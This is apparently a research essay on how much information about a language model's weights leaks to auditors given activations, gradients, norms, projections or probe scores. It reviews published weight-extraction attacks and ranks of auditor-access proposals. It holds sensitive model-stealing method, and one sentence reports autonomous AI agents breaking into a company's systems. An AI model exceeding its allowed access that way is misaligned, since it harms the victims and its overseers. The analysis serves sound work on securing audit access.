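The row w₃ itself stays unknown, and with it one vector added to every row of the matrix. This vector has no effect on the model's output, because it adds the same number to every logit. Backward equations do not reveal it either. The entries of p − e_t add up to zero, so any vector common to all the rows cancels out of Wᵀ(p − e_t). (In a model that reuses the output matrix for its input embeddings, the common vector does matter. There, an auditor with activation access can read the rows directly, because each one is the first hidden state of the corresponding token, apart from any fixed scaling.)

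For Llama-3-8B, this takes 4,096 texts and 8,192 gradients. If the developer returns hidden states and probabilities directly, a single text of a little over 4,096 tokens could be enough. Seeing f makes a difference. From logits alone, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) recovers the output matrix only up to an unknown linear transformation of the hidden state. Gradient access adds little for an auditor who already has f and the probabilities. Determining this matrix from the backward equations would take 128,255 independent errors, one fewer than the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

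### Weights that no input reaches

So far, the auditor has been able to find as many independent inputs as the equations require. In some networks, those inputs do not exist. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, builds a small example, a single MLP block with a residual connection:

g = norm(x + W₂ tanh(W₁x)), with x = Bs

The hidden state x has 64 entries, but the network computes it from a vector s with only eight, so x always lies in an eight-dimensional space. The MLP has 32 neurons, so W₁ has 32 × 64 = 2,048 entries. Eight independent inputs determine only eight of the 64 dimensions in each row of W₁, which leaves 32 × 56 = 1,792 unknowns, or 87.5% of the total. Khilar confirms this by making a large change to W₁ that acts only on the 56 unused dimensions, which leaves the outputs the same to about 14 decimal places.

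Khilar considers an outsider who has recovered the final hidden states up to a rotation and cannot see inside the block. This outsider also cannot tell how many neurons the block has, since two extra neurons with the same input weights and opposite output weights cancel exactly. Reading the activations removes that uncertainty because it reveals both neurons. But the activations contain no information about the 1,792 entries, however many texts the auditor runs.

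Errors do. The derivative of the loss with respect to x has 64 entries, and it describes how the loss would change if x moved in any direction, including the 56 directions in which no input ever moves it. The count of unknowns after r_δ independent errors is

(32 − r_δ)(64 − 8)

which is 896 for 16 errors and zero for 32. There are 32 neurons, so 32 independent errors can exist as long as the columns of W₂ are independent and the auditor can vary the loss enough.

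The auditor also needs both sides of the backward equation, δ and W₁ᵀδ. In this toy model, the weight gradient of B contains the full derivative with respect to x, and the weight gradient of W₂ contains the derivative with respect to the residual sum. Subtracting the second from the first leaves W₁ᵀδ. If the developer returned only the gradient of W₁, the auditor would have δ but not W₁ᵀδ, and all 1,792 entries would stay hidden. The derivative with respect to s would not help, because it has only eight entries, all of which depend on how W₁ acts on reachable inputs.

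These weights do not affect the network's behaviour on any input it can receive, so somebody who wants a working copy can fill in any numbers. I think a developer who relies on unreachable weights for protection has therefore protected nothing of value. The weights may still be worth knowing for an audit that involves steering, because steering can move the hidden state into the unused dimensions, where they do affect behaviour.

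Language models are less extreme than this toy example. Nonlinear functions spread the inputs across more directions. In the example, the hidden states leaving the block span 40 dimensions, although they still depend on only eight numbers. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected 10 million activation vectors of each type from Llama-3.1-8B and other models and computed their effective rank, a count of directions that gives less weight to weak ones. The effective rank of hidden states was around 90% of the maximum. Directions that no input can reach are probably rare in such models, and a more common problem is directions that the auditor's texts happen not to reach.

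### Nearly dependent inputs

Counting independent inputs assumes exact arithmetic, but real activations have rounding errors. Suppose one row of W is (2, 3) and the auditor has the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 0.01). The outputs are 2 and 2.03, and dividing their difference by 0.01 gives the second weight, 3. In bfloat16, the computer stores 2.03 as 2.03125, and the auditor gets 3.125 instead. If the second input is (1, 0.001), the output 2.003 rounds to 2, and the auditor concludes that the weight is zero. In both cases the inputs are independent, but they differ too little, relative to the rounding error, for the auditor to recover the weight accurately.

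A poor numerical method for solving the equations makes this worse. The textbook least-squares solution puts the inputs into the columns of a matrix X and the outputs into Z, then computes ZXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹. Forming XXᵀ squares the strength of every direction, so one that is a thousand times weaker than the strongest becomes a million times weaker. Parkina and Rakhuba (2025), in *COALA*, had this problem when compressing Llama 3 models. Several layers had inputs with a few extremely weak directions, and methods that formed XXᵀ had large errors at every degree of compression. A QR decomposition, which factorises X without squaring it, avoided the problem. It can also process the inputs in chunks, which an auditor with many thousands of tokens would need.

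Methods that avoid the matrix inversion don't work for ordinary text. Akrout and colleagues estimate weights with a "weight mirror", which feeds random noise into a layer and averages the products of inputs and outputs. If the entries of the input are independent and have equal variance, the average is proportional to W. In *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks*, Ikemoto (2026) uses a related method that fits each output to one input at a time, and warns that correlated inputs bias the result. If z = x₁ + 2x₂ and the two inputs have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, fitting z to x₁ alone gives a weight of 2 instead of 1. More data does not reduce this bias. Inputs from real text are correlated, so an auditor has to solve for all the weights in a row together.

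Forward equations are likely to be least accurate for W_down, the matrix that needs the most of them. Jha and Reagen (*Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, 2025) trained small Llama-style models with MLPs of different widths and examined the vectors that W_down multiplies. Doubling the width increased the number of strong directions by only about a third to a half, while a measure that includes weak directions nearly doubled. In wide MLPs, these vectors therefore vary little along many directions, and an auditor would have to measure W_down along all of them.

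The errors have weak directions too. *MAC* (2025) reports that optimisers that invert the error covariance occasionally crash in large-scale training. The auditor can enlarge the errors by choosing unlikely targets, but this does not guarantee that the errors vary in direction. Using errors for W_down reduces the number of directions the auditor must measure from 14,336 to 4,096, but some of those may still be weak.

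Weights along weak directions usually matter little on ordinary text, for the same reason that they are hard to measure. Someone copying the model could often tolerate mistakes in these weights. The exception is a direction that is strong in very few texts and weak on average because it is absent from the rest.

### What errors are worth to someone with activations

For a block of Llama-3-8B, reducing the number of tokens from 14,336 to 4,096 is a modest saving, since even 14,336 tokens is only the length of a long article. It also saves the auditor almost no computing time, because a forward and backward pass on 4,096 tokens takes about as much computation as a forward pass on 12,288. If the developer returns only summed gradients and the auditor has to isolate the errors one prediction at a time, obtaining the errors takes far more computation than the extra tokens would have.

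A better reason to want gradients is their wider coverage. Someone might train a model to misbehave when a rare phrase appears, and the phrase might move the input of W_down in a direction that ordinary text never produces. Forward equations from ordinary text don't determine how the matrix responds to that direction. With 4,096 independent errors, an auditor has the whole matrix, including that response, without finding the phrase. They would still have to work out that the direction matters, but they could at least search the weights for it.

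An auditor with write access to a layer's input can get the same coverage without gradients. If they replace the input with a vector that has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, they can read one column of W from the output, and they can repeat this for every column to recover all of W. Gradients therefore have a coverage advantage only over read-only access to activations.

An auditor who has determined every weight matrix from activations could compute the errors on any text without further gradients. If the forward equations left the weights undetermined in some directions, the computed errors would lack the components along those directions. Ikemoto trained small networks in a similar way, estimating the weights from forward passes and using the estimates to carry the error backwards. On a subset of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, accuracy stayed within two percentage points of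 ordinary backpropagation.

Gradients from a training run could also reveal the weights. Akrout and colleagues describe a 1994 observation by Kolen and Pollack: if two different matrices receive identical updates and identical weight decay, the gap between them shrinks by the same fraction at every step. An observer who saw every update could apply the same updates and decay to a random matrix and, given enough steps, end up with a close copy of W without solving any equations. An auditor of a finished model does not see those updates, but one who monitors training might, so developers should not treat the two kinds of gradient access as equally safe.

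## Published weight-recovery attacks and how far they bear on gradients

The linear equations require an auditor to see the input and output of every secret matrix. Researchers who have recovered real weights usually saw less, often only a network's final outputs, and attacked much smaller networks or a single layer of a large one. The best-known attack that uses gradients relies on input gradients, which contain different information about the weights than weight gradients do.

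### Finding neurons with input gradients

Some companies explain a model's decision by highlighting the parts of the input that affected it. The simplest such explanation is the input gradient. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) showed that these explanations can be used to reconstruct the model. One input gradient of a linear model reveals every weight, as with the bare linear layer described earlier.

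Milli and colleagues count that recovering the weights of a one-layer classifier of handwritten digits, whose images have 784 pixels, takes one query with an input gradient and 784 queries without. Someone with weight gradients instead would have to work out the weights from the model's outputs, and each query would give one equation.

Their main theorem covers a network with one hidden layer of h ReLU neurons:

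f(x) = w₁ max(A₁·x, 0) + … + w_h max(A_h·x, 0)

Here A_i is the vector of neuron i's input weights and w_i is its output weight. The network has no biases, and the theorem assumes that the vectors A_i are linearly independent, so there cannot be more neurons than inputs. The hyperplane A_i·x = 0 is neuron i's boundary, with the neuron active on one side and inactive on the other. The input gradient is the sum of w_iA_i over the active neurons, so it is constant between boundaries and gains or loses one term when the input crosses one.

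The attack picks a random line segment in the input space and compares the input gradients at its ends and midpoint. It keeps a half in which the gradient changes and repeats until the segment is very short. The short segment then almost certainly contains only one boundary, so the difference between the gradients at its ends is w_iA_i or −w_iA_i. The attack continues along the original segment to the next boundary.

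Suppose a network has two neurons, with A₁ = (1, 0), w₁ = 2, A₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and w₂ = −1. Along the line of points (t, 1), the attacker sees three gradients:

| Position | Active neurons | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|
| t below −1.33 | None | (0, 0) |
| t between −1.33 and 0 | The second | (−0.6, −0.8) |
| t above 0 | Both | (1.4, −0.8) |

The two changes are (−0.6, −0.8) and (2, 0), which are w₂A₂ and w₁A₁. They don't show on which side of its boundary each neuron is active. If A₂ were (−0.6, −0.8), the second neuron would switch off at t = −1.33 instead of switching on, and the gradient would change by the same amount. To find the active sides, the attack evaluates f at 2h points and solves a system of linear equations.

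The number of queries grows as h log h and does not depend on the number of inputs, d. This is close to the minimum, because the network has dh + h parameters and each query returns only about d numbers. An attacker who sees only outputs needs on the order of dh queries.

Weight gradients would also reveal this network. Suppose the developer returns the derivatives of f itself. The derivative with respect to w_i is max(A_i·x, 0), the neuron's activation. The derivative with respect to A_i is w_i x if the neuron is active and zero otherwise, so the attacker can compute w_i whenever the neuron is active. A neuron that is inactive on x is active on −x, so querying both gives A_i·x for every neuron. The attacker can then solve for all the input weights using d linearly independent inputs and their negatives.

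This takes 2d queries and doesn't require searching for boundaries. An input gradient contains d numbers that come directly from the secret vectors, whereas the weight gradients contain only one new number per neuron, that neuron's response to x. An attack that uses input gradients therefore needs fewer queries when a network has many more inputs than neurons.

Milli and colleagues also tried a practical shortcut on larger networks, training a copy to match the original's outputs and input gradients. For a convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only predictions. For the same kind of network on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, the figures were 100 and 10,000.

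These experiments are weak evidence about weight recovery because they measured whether the copy classified images correctly, which two networks can do with very different weights. Gradients also helped less on more complex models, reducing the number of queries a hundredfold on small networks but only tenfold on the image classifiers VGG11 and ResNet-18. The hundredfold reduction is therefore a poor guide to language models.

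### Recovering small networks without gradients

In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) noted that nobody had implemented the exact attack, which was then only a theorem, and built a version that needs no gradients. Their attacker sees the network's logits as 64-bit numbers and estimates slopes by changing the input slightly, as in the finite-difference method described earlier.

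They also sped up the search. Along a segment that crosses one boundary, the output follows two straight lines, so the attacker can compute where they meet instead of repeatedly halving the segment. If the true output at that point differs from the predicted one, the segment contains more than one boundary and the attacker has to divide it.

Jagielski and colleagues tested this on digit classifiers with one hidden layer and between 12,500 and 100,000 parameters. The attack took about 150,000 queries for the smallest network and 1.2 million for the largest. The copies of the smaller networks agreed with the originals on all 10,000 test images, and the copy of the largest disagreed on two.

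Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) extended the method to deeper networks in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. Their attack recovers the first layer, uses it to compute the inputs to the second, and continues layer by layer to the output. The attacker knows the architecture and sees outputs computed in 64-bit arithmetic. In the table, 784-128-1 means a network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and one output.

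| Attack | Network | Parameters | Queries | Largest weight error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 1.2 million | 0.3 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 0.000000001 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 0.000000000001 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 0.000000007 |

The large error in the first row comes from rare failures. Jagielski and colleagues recovered the first weight matrix to an average precision of 23 bits, but about one slope estimate in 10,000 was badly wrong.

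Withholding gradients did not protect these networks, because the attackers could measure slopes themselves. Language models are much harder to attack this way. In a 2024 paper on production models, Carlini and colleagues list five obstacles. The inputs are tokens, so an attacker cannot change them slightly. The activation functions are not ReLUs, and the models contain attention, normalisation and residual connections. The models are also orders of magnitude larger, and they return outputs at limited precision.

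An auditor who sees the inputs and outputs of each matrix avoids most of these obstacles. The auditor can get the equations from any sufficiently varied set of texts, without making small changes to an input. The nonlinear functions and the attention step operate between the matrices, so they do not appear in the forward equations. The number of tokens required grows with the width of a matrix, not with the total number of weights.

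Depth also matters less for an auditor with activations than for an attacker. Jagielski and colleagues explain that in a deep network the attacker cannot easily tell which layer a boundary belongs to, has only indirect control over the inputs to later layers, and carries errors from each recovered layer into the next. The auditor reads each matrix's input directly, so an error in recovering one matrix does not affect the others.

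Limited precision remains a problem. The ReLU attacks had 64-bit outputs, but an auditor who receives activations in bfloat16 would have trouble with the weak directions described in the previous section.

### The output layer of production models

The 2024 attack by Carlini and colleagues recovered weights from commercial language models using only their outputs. OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. The attacker could recover all the logits for a prompt by adding a large bias to four tokens at a time and comparing each with a fixed reference token. This takes about 25,000 queries per prompt for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

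The attacker repeats this for more prompts than the hidden state has entries, h, and puts the logits into the columns of a matrix Q. Since every column is the output matrix W times a final hidden state,

Q = WH

where the columns of H are the hidden states. The rank of Q is normally h, which reveals the model's width. Factorising Q then gives WG, where G is an unknown invertible h × h matrix.

For ada, an older OpenAI model with 1,024 entries in its hidden state, extracting WG took fewer than 20 million queries and cost $4. For babbage, with 2,048 entries, it took fewer than 40 million and cost $12. The recovered matrices were almost identical to the real ones once the researchers allowed for G. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct for $200. They chose not to extract its matrix, which they estimated would cost $2,000. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to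 block the attack or make it more expensive.

No number of logits can determine W exactly. Suppose a second model has the hidden state Sf wherever the first has f, for some invertible matrix S, and has the output matrix WS⁻¹. The two models return the same logits:

(WS⁻¹)(Sf) = Wf

Changing the earlier weight matrices to match S makes the rest of the second model consistent with this. In a model with root-mean-square normalisation, S must be a rotation or reflection, because other matrices would change the lengths that the normalisation step divides by.

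This restriction lets an attacker narrow down G. Apart from the learned gains, normalised hidden states all have the same length, so they lie on a sphere. Multiplying by W turns the sphere into an ellipsoid, and fitting an ellipsoid to the observed logits determines W up to a rotation or reflection. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this on Pythia-14M, a very small open model. For a hidden state of 4,096 entries, an attacker would need to collect about 8.4 million complete logit vectors and solve a linear system with roughly as many unknowns, which is impractical.

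Weight gradients remove the ambiguity. The gradient at the output layer is (p − e_t)fᵀ for the first model and (p − e_t)(Sf)ᵀ for the second, so an auditor can tell the two models apart even though their probabilities are the same. For Llama-3-8B, the 8,192 gradients described earlier would determine all 16.8 million entries of G. Even one gradient would show the model's width, because the gradient matrix has one column per entry of the hidden state.

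Someone who only wants a working output layer may not care about G, since they can train new layers to produce hidden states in the coordinates of the matrix they recovered. But G matters to someone assembling a copy of the model from several recovered matrices. Weights that an auditor computes from activations are in the model's own coordinates, so an output matrix in different coordinates would not fit them.

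Large models often store each weight in 4 or 8 bits, so a weight can take only a limited set of values. Carlini and colleagues suggest that an attacker could look for the G that turns every recovered entry into an allowed value, though the general problem is computationally intractable. The task is much easier for an auditor who has the true hidden states. Once the auditor's estimates of the individual weights are accurate enough, the auditor can round each one to the nearest allowed value to get the exact weight.

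### A private layer on a public model

In *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (2021), Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues attacked text classifiers built on public encoders such as BERT. A developer takes the public encoder, adds a small secret layer that turns its final vector into scores for two or three classes, and trains the result on private data. The attacker has the original encoder and can send texts to the finished classifier, which returns the log-probability of each class.

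If the developer leaves the encoder unchanged during training, the attacker can run it on any text to get the exact input to the secret layer. The difference between two classes' log-probabilities is then a linear function of that known input, as at the output layer of a language model. BERT-base produces a vector of 768 entries, so the function has 769 unknowns, including the bias. For a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, 769 queries were enough to build a copy that agreed with the original on every test input. The queries were ordinary sentences, so a developer watching for strange inputs would not have noticed them.

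The attack recovered very little that was secret. With two classes, it determines the differences between the two rows of weights and between the two biases, 769 numbers in total. The encoder, which contains almost all of the model's weights, was already public.

The results were worse when the developer had trained the encoder along with the secret layer. The public encoder then only approximated the secret layer's inputs, and agreement fell to 83% on film reviews after 1,821 queries. On a harder task with three classes, in which the model judges how one sentence relates to another, agreement was 44% after 3,456 queries, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

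Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues improved on this by first training their copy of the encoder to imitate the classifier, then solving for the last layer. With 39,270 queries, the copy of BERT-base agreed with the original on 75% of the three-class examples. Imitation alone achieved almost the same agreement.

An auditor who can read the true input to the last layer is in the same position as the attacker with an unchanged encoder, no matter how much private training the model has had. The lower scores show how much worse the attack works when the attacker has to guess the activations.

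### Weights from random fluctuations

Ikemoto used the weight mirror introduced earlier to estimate weights inside a network from forward signals alone. The main experiment trained a tiny network on the sine function, with one input, two hidden layers of 64 units and one output. Backpropagation passes errors back through the last two weight matrices, so the method had to estimate 4,160 weights.

Each hidden unit in this network outputs 0 or 1 at random, with probabilities that depend on its input. The network processes every input 64 times, and the units' outputs fluctuate between runs. To estimate the weight from unit i to unit j, the method uses the formula

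weight ≈ covariance of i's output and j's input / variance of i's output

where j's input is the weighted sum before the activation function. For example, if j's input is higher by 0.3 on average whenever unit i outputs 1, and the other units fluctuate independently, the weight is 0.3. In the sine experiment, the weight updates calculated from these estimates were close to those from ordinary backpropagation.

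The estimates work because each unit has its own source of noise, which keeps the fluctuations nearly uncorrelated. Ikemoto found that the bias from correlations grows with depth. An ordinary language model has no such noise, so an auditor would need write access to add it.

The experiment gives little indication of how accurately an auditor could estimate the weights of a model that has billions of them.

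### What the tests have covered

Research on using explanation methods to steal models has since grown. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) compares 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, including 13 in which the attacker tries to copy a model. In one of these, MEGEX, the attacker used input gradients to train a copy of an image classifier without any real images. On CIFAR-10, the copy reached 81% accuracy after 2.5 million queries, compared with 20 million for the researchers' reproduction of an earlier method.

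Oksuz and colleagues criticise calling such attacks "black-box" just because the parameters are hidden. An attacker can learn nearly as much from a service that returns input gradients as from direct access to the model. They list input gradients, but not weight gradients, among the signals used in these studies. They also leave out data leaks from federated learning, where attackers have weight gradients but already know the weights.

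They recommend measuring what an explanation adds by comparing the same attacker's results with and without it, using the same number of queries. For weight gradients, this would mean giving one auditor a language model's activations and another both activations and weight gradients, then comparing how accurately they recover the weights. The recovery attacks on ReLU networks, output layers and text classifiers neither included this comparison nor used weight gradients, so they don't show how well the algebra works at the scale and precision of a real language model.

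### The evidence behind a warning to developers

Charnock and colleagues cite three of these papers to support their warning about reverse engineering from activations and gradients. They say that evaluators might recover "internal parameters" (Milli and colleagues), "embedding layers" (the 2024 attack on production models) or "even weights" (Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues).

The first citation supports a narrower claim. Milli and colleagues prove that input gradients, together with outputs, reveal a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Their proof does not cover weight gradients, activations or transformers. Charnock and colleagues describe gradients as "training signals", which fits weight gradients better than input gradients.

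The 2024 attack recovered an embedding layer from production models, up to the unknown matrix G, using only the access that ordinary customers had. It used neither activations nor gradients, so it is better evidence for Charnock and colleagues' separate warning that log-probabilities can reveal a model's architecture.

In the third paper, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues recovered one small layer on top of an encoder they already had, which is less than the phrase "even weights" suggests. Their attack used no gradients, but it is the most relevant of the three to activation access because they prove that enough known inputs and logits completely determine a linear layer. The same argument applies to any matrix whose inputs and outputs an auditor can read, so the warning is sound for activations, even though none of the cited attacks reconstructed a whole language model.

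Charnock and colleagues add that developers can reduce the risk by keeping the parameters on their own servers. That does not stop the kind of attack they cite, because all three papers assume the attacker never receives the secret parameters.

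## What an interface for auditors could return

To stop auditors from calculating the weights, a developer could withhold whole kinds of information, such as gradients, or limit how many numbers an auditor receives. Most proposals for auditor access base permissions on the kind of information.

### How proposals rank activations and gradients

In Casper and colleagues' scheme, auditors can read activations with grey-box access, but need at least de facto white-box access for gradient-based attacks, which search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Charnock and colleagues make a similar distinction, and also classify ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box and fine-tuning with a custom loss function as white-box. They suggest white-box access for models whose capabilities have increased sharply, or when the decision to release a model depends on the audit.

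The definition of white-box access in *Frontier AI Auditing* omits gradients, but an appendix lists them in the same entry as activations and attention patterns. Weights have a separate entry that specifies privacy-preserving access. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) list activations, gradients and weights separately, and define gradient access as seeing the derivatives with respect to the weights without applying the update. They say some practical safety research needs this access, but their core features for a research interface, such as logits and fine-tuning, include neither gradients nor activations.

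Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) wrote *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. The framework rates the security risks of each kind of access. It rates reading a model's internals as a high risk for model theft, with a single rating for activations and weights. Its definition of white-box access includes gradients, but it doesn't rate them separately.

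| Proposal | Reading activations | Gradients | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box |
| Charnock and colleagues | Grey-box | White-box | Not listed |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Model internals | Model internals | Separate entry |
| Hurel and colleagues | Grey-box if partial | White-box | White-box |

Returning activations but withholding gradients does little to protect the weights, because activations on enough varied texts already determine them. A gradient summed over a long text can reveal less than the activations do. Treating activations and gradients as the same level of access fits the algebra better.

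Hurel and colleagues rate read access as a high risk for model theft, which is reasonable if reading is unlimited. But one activation vector from a 70-billion-parameter model may have only 8,192 entries, so the same rating cannot suit both that vector and the full set of weights. They rate write access lower, as a medium risk, but that order is doubtful because an auditor who can set a layer's input and read its output can copy the layer's weight matrix one column at a time. They describe their ratings as indicative and open to revision.

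If auditors with de facto white-box access could see the output of every process they ran, they could print the weights. The developer therefore has to control what leaves the server, whatever the auditors run there.

Weight gradients are also the wrong choice for some audits. Attacks that search for harmful prompts use the input gradient, which has 8,192 entries per token in a model of this width, compared with 70 billion entries in the weight gradient.

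In practice, auditors often get far less than any of this. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. *Model access for third-parties* (2026), a forum post, lists five reasons why outsiders may fall behind a developer's own staff, including unreleased models, high prices and missing fine-tuning tools. None of the five reasons involves gradients. Commercial fine-tuning services compute gradients on the customer's data but do not normally return them.

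### What deeper access added in three simulated audits

Goyal and colleagues measured how much auditors gain from deeper access to a model. They simulated an auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out one audit task. They varied the probe's size, the number of queries it could make and its level of access. At the lowest level, the probe saw only the model's outputs. Higher levels added logits or log-probabilities, then hidden layers, starting with those nearest the output.

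In one task, the probe estimated how differently a small classifier treated two groups of people. Deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 in all but the smallest probes. This makes sense because the quantity being estimated is a difference between average outputs, which an auditor can see without looking inside the model.

In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input. The probe's score was its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random manipulated response above a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. With outputs alone, the probe scored about 0.5 however many queries it had. Adding logits raised the score by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by 0.06 and the first hidden layer by 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing.

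The last task was to detect lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the AUROC on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With one hidden layer, the AUROC was 0.92 from 100 transcripts and 0.98 from 3,000. With no hidden layers, it was 0.90 even from 3,000 transcripts.

The probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lie they had not seen in training. With the most data and full access, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, adding hidden layers made the results worse, perhaps because the probe learned details specific to its training examples.

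The lie detector also received very few numbers. For each layer, Goyal and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the tokens of a reply and reduced the result to 256 numbers. For 3,000 transcripts, that is 768,000 numbers per layer, or about 1.5 MB at 16 bits each. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB, roughly 90,000 times as much.

The study did not test gradients or weights, so it cannot show whether gradients would have improved any of the audits. It does show that auditors can benefit from a model's internals without receiving anything close to a full set of activations.

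### Full gradients and separate factors

A full per-example gradient has one entry for each weight. For a model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters, that is 140 GB per text, regardless of the text's length. A thousand texts would take 140 TB.

The developer could send the layer inputs and errors separately instead. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, a text of T tokens then takes T(m + n) numbers instead of mn. The factors are smaller when

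T < mn / (m + n)

which for an 8,192-square matrix means fewer than 4,096 tokens. For a 1,000-token text, the factors have 16.4 million entries and the gradient has 67.1 million.

Matrices that share an input need only one copy of it. In Llama-3.3 70B, one of the models in the lie-detection study, the inputs and errors of all 80 blocks total about 11 million numbers per token, or 22 MB. A 1,000-token text therefore takes 22 GB. The factors for the whole model take less space than the gradient for texts of up to about 6,200 tokens.

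The factors take up less space than the gradient but reveal more. They give each token's input and error exactly, with no scale ambiguity. Anyone who has the factors can multiply and add them to get the gradient, but it is generally impossible to recover the factors from the gradient of a text with many tokens. A developer who switches to factors to save bandwidth therefore discloses more, and a cap measured in gigabytes would not account for the difference.

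### Norms and inner products

The norm of a gradient is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For one token, it equals the length of δ times the length of x. In the multiplication table from the start, the squared entries add up to 7.5, so the norm is 2.74, which is also √1.25 × √6.

Gradient norms can show which texts and layers produce strong training signals, but they contain very little information about individual weights. One norm per matrix in Llama-3.3 70B is 561 numbers per text. Even if each number gave an independent equation, an auditor would need about 125 million texts to have as many equations as weights. The equations would also be nonlinear and very hard to solve.

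An inner product compares the gradients of two examples by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For two single tokens, it separates into

⟨δxᵀ, δ′x′ᵀ⟩ = (δ·δ′)(x·x′)

The inner product of two examples' gradients predicts how training on one affects the other. A small gradient step of size η on the first example changes the loss on the second by about −η times the inner product. If the first token again has x = (1, 2, −1) and δ = (0.5, −1), and the second has x′ = (1, 1, 0) and δ′ = (1, −1), the inner product is (δ · δ′)(x · x′) = 1.5 × 3 = 4.5. A step of 0.01 on the first should then lower the second's loss by about 0.045. An auditor could use this to look for harmless-looking training examples that push a model towards harmful answers.

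Some grey-box services already let an auditor make a rough estimate of the inner product between two texts' gradients. The auditor fine-tunes the model for one plain gradient step on text A, reads the log-probabilities of text B before and after, and divides the change in B's loss by −η, where η is the learning rate. Charnock and colleagues rank both permissions below gradient access. Fine-tuning services often use other update rules and many steps, which makes the estimate less accurate.

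An interface that returns only norms can also give away inner products if it accepts batches:

‖G_A + G_B‖² = ‖G_A‖² + ‖G_B‖² + 2⟨G_A, G_B⟩

The auditor asks for the norms of A, B and the two together, then solves for the last term.

Inner products don't determine the gradients' coordinates, because rotating all the gradients together leaves every inner product unchanged. At the output layer, however, an auditor who sees the predicted probabilities knows both errors, and can divide the inner product of two gradients by δ·δ′ to get the inner product of the two final hidden states. With 4,096 independent texts and a hidden state of 4,096 entries, the inner products of all pairs determine the hidden states up to a rotation or reflection. Combining these hidden states with the probabilities gives the output matrix up to the same rotation or reflection, apart from a vector common to all its rows.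 This takes about 8.4 million inner products but only 4,096 texts, whereas the ellipsoid fit described earlier would have needed about 8.4 million complete logit vectors to get that far.

A developer can prevent this by returning one inner product for the whole model, so that auditors see only the sum over all layers and not the output layer's contribution by itself. The developer should also accept only texts as input. If auditors could submit their own matrices for comparison, they could get a single entry of the gradient by submitting a matrix with one 1 and zeros elsewhere.

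### Random projections and probe scores

A random projection compresses a gradient into a short list of numbers, each a randomly weighted sum of all the gradient's entries. With suitable scaling, the inner product of two lists approximates the inner product of the original gradients. The typical error is about 1/√k of the product of the two gradients' norms, where k is the number of entries in each list. With 10,000 entries, the error is about 1% of that product, and each list takes 20 KB, compared with 140 GB for the full gradient.

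If the auditor knows the random weights used in the projections, each returned number gives a linear equation in the gradient's entries. There are normally far too few equations to solve for the gradient, but a single token's gradient is an outer product, which has far fewer free numbers than an arbitrary matrix. An 8,192 × 8,192 outer product has 16,383, so a few times that many projections can be enough to reconstruct it.

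Even a short random projection of the output layer's gradient can reveal the final hidden state. Subtracting the projections for two targets on the same text gives equations whose only unknowns are the entries of that hidden state. If it has 8,192 entries and each projection returns 1,000 numbers, ten targets give nine differences and therefore 9,000 equations, which is more than the number of unknowns. Keeping the random weights secret, or projecting the whole model's gradient at once, blocks this calculation.

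Returning probe scores limits what an auditor learns from activations more directly. The auditor sends a direction w, and the server returns w·x for each token. Bucknall and Trager point out that researchers may be able to train a probe on activations without seeing them. Remote-execution tools such as nnsight already work this way on open-weight models. Researchers submit operations, and the host's machine runs them.

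One score reveals one component of x. An auditor who can send 8,192 independent directions for the same layer can recover the whole vector, so the developer has to limit the number of directions as well as the number of texts. If an auditor sees only the same 100 directions of a layer's input, sending more texts does not reveal the other 8,092, so the auditor lacks the complete inputs needed for the linear equations in W.

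Reducing the vector to 256 numbers, as in the lie-detection study, would give the same kind of protection as long as the projection stayed fixed. If the developer chose a new known projection for every request, 32 requests on the same text would reveal the full vector.

The trained probe should stay on the server too. When a linear probe starts at zero, standard training methods build its weights by adding up multiples of the training activations. If an auditor trains such a probe on a single example and downloads it, its weights are a multiple of that example's activation.

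### Adapters from fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a large model by training relatively few parameters. It leaves the weight matrix W unchanged and trains two narrow matrices, A and B, so that the layer computes (W + BA)x. The rank r is the number of rows in A and columns in B. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) gives a typical range of 1 to 64 for r. For an 8,192-square matrix and a rank of 16, the adapter has 262,144 entries, about 0.4% as many as W.

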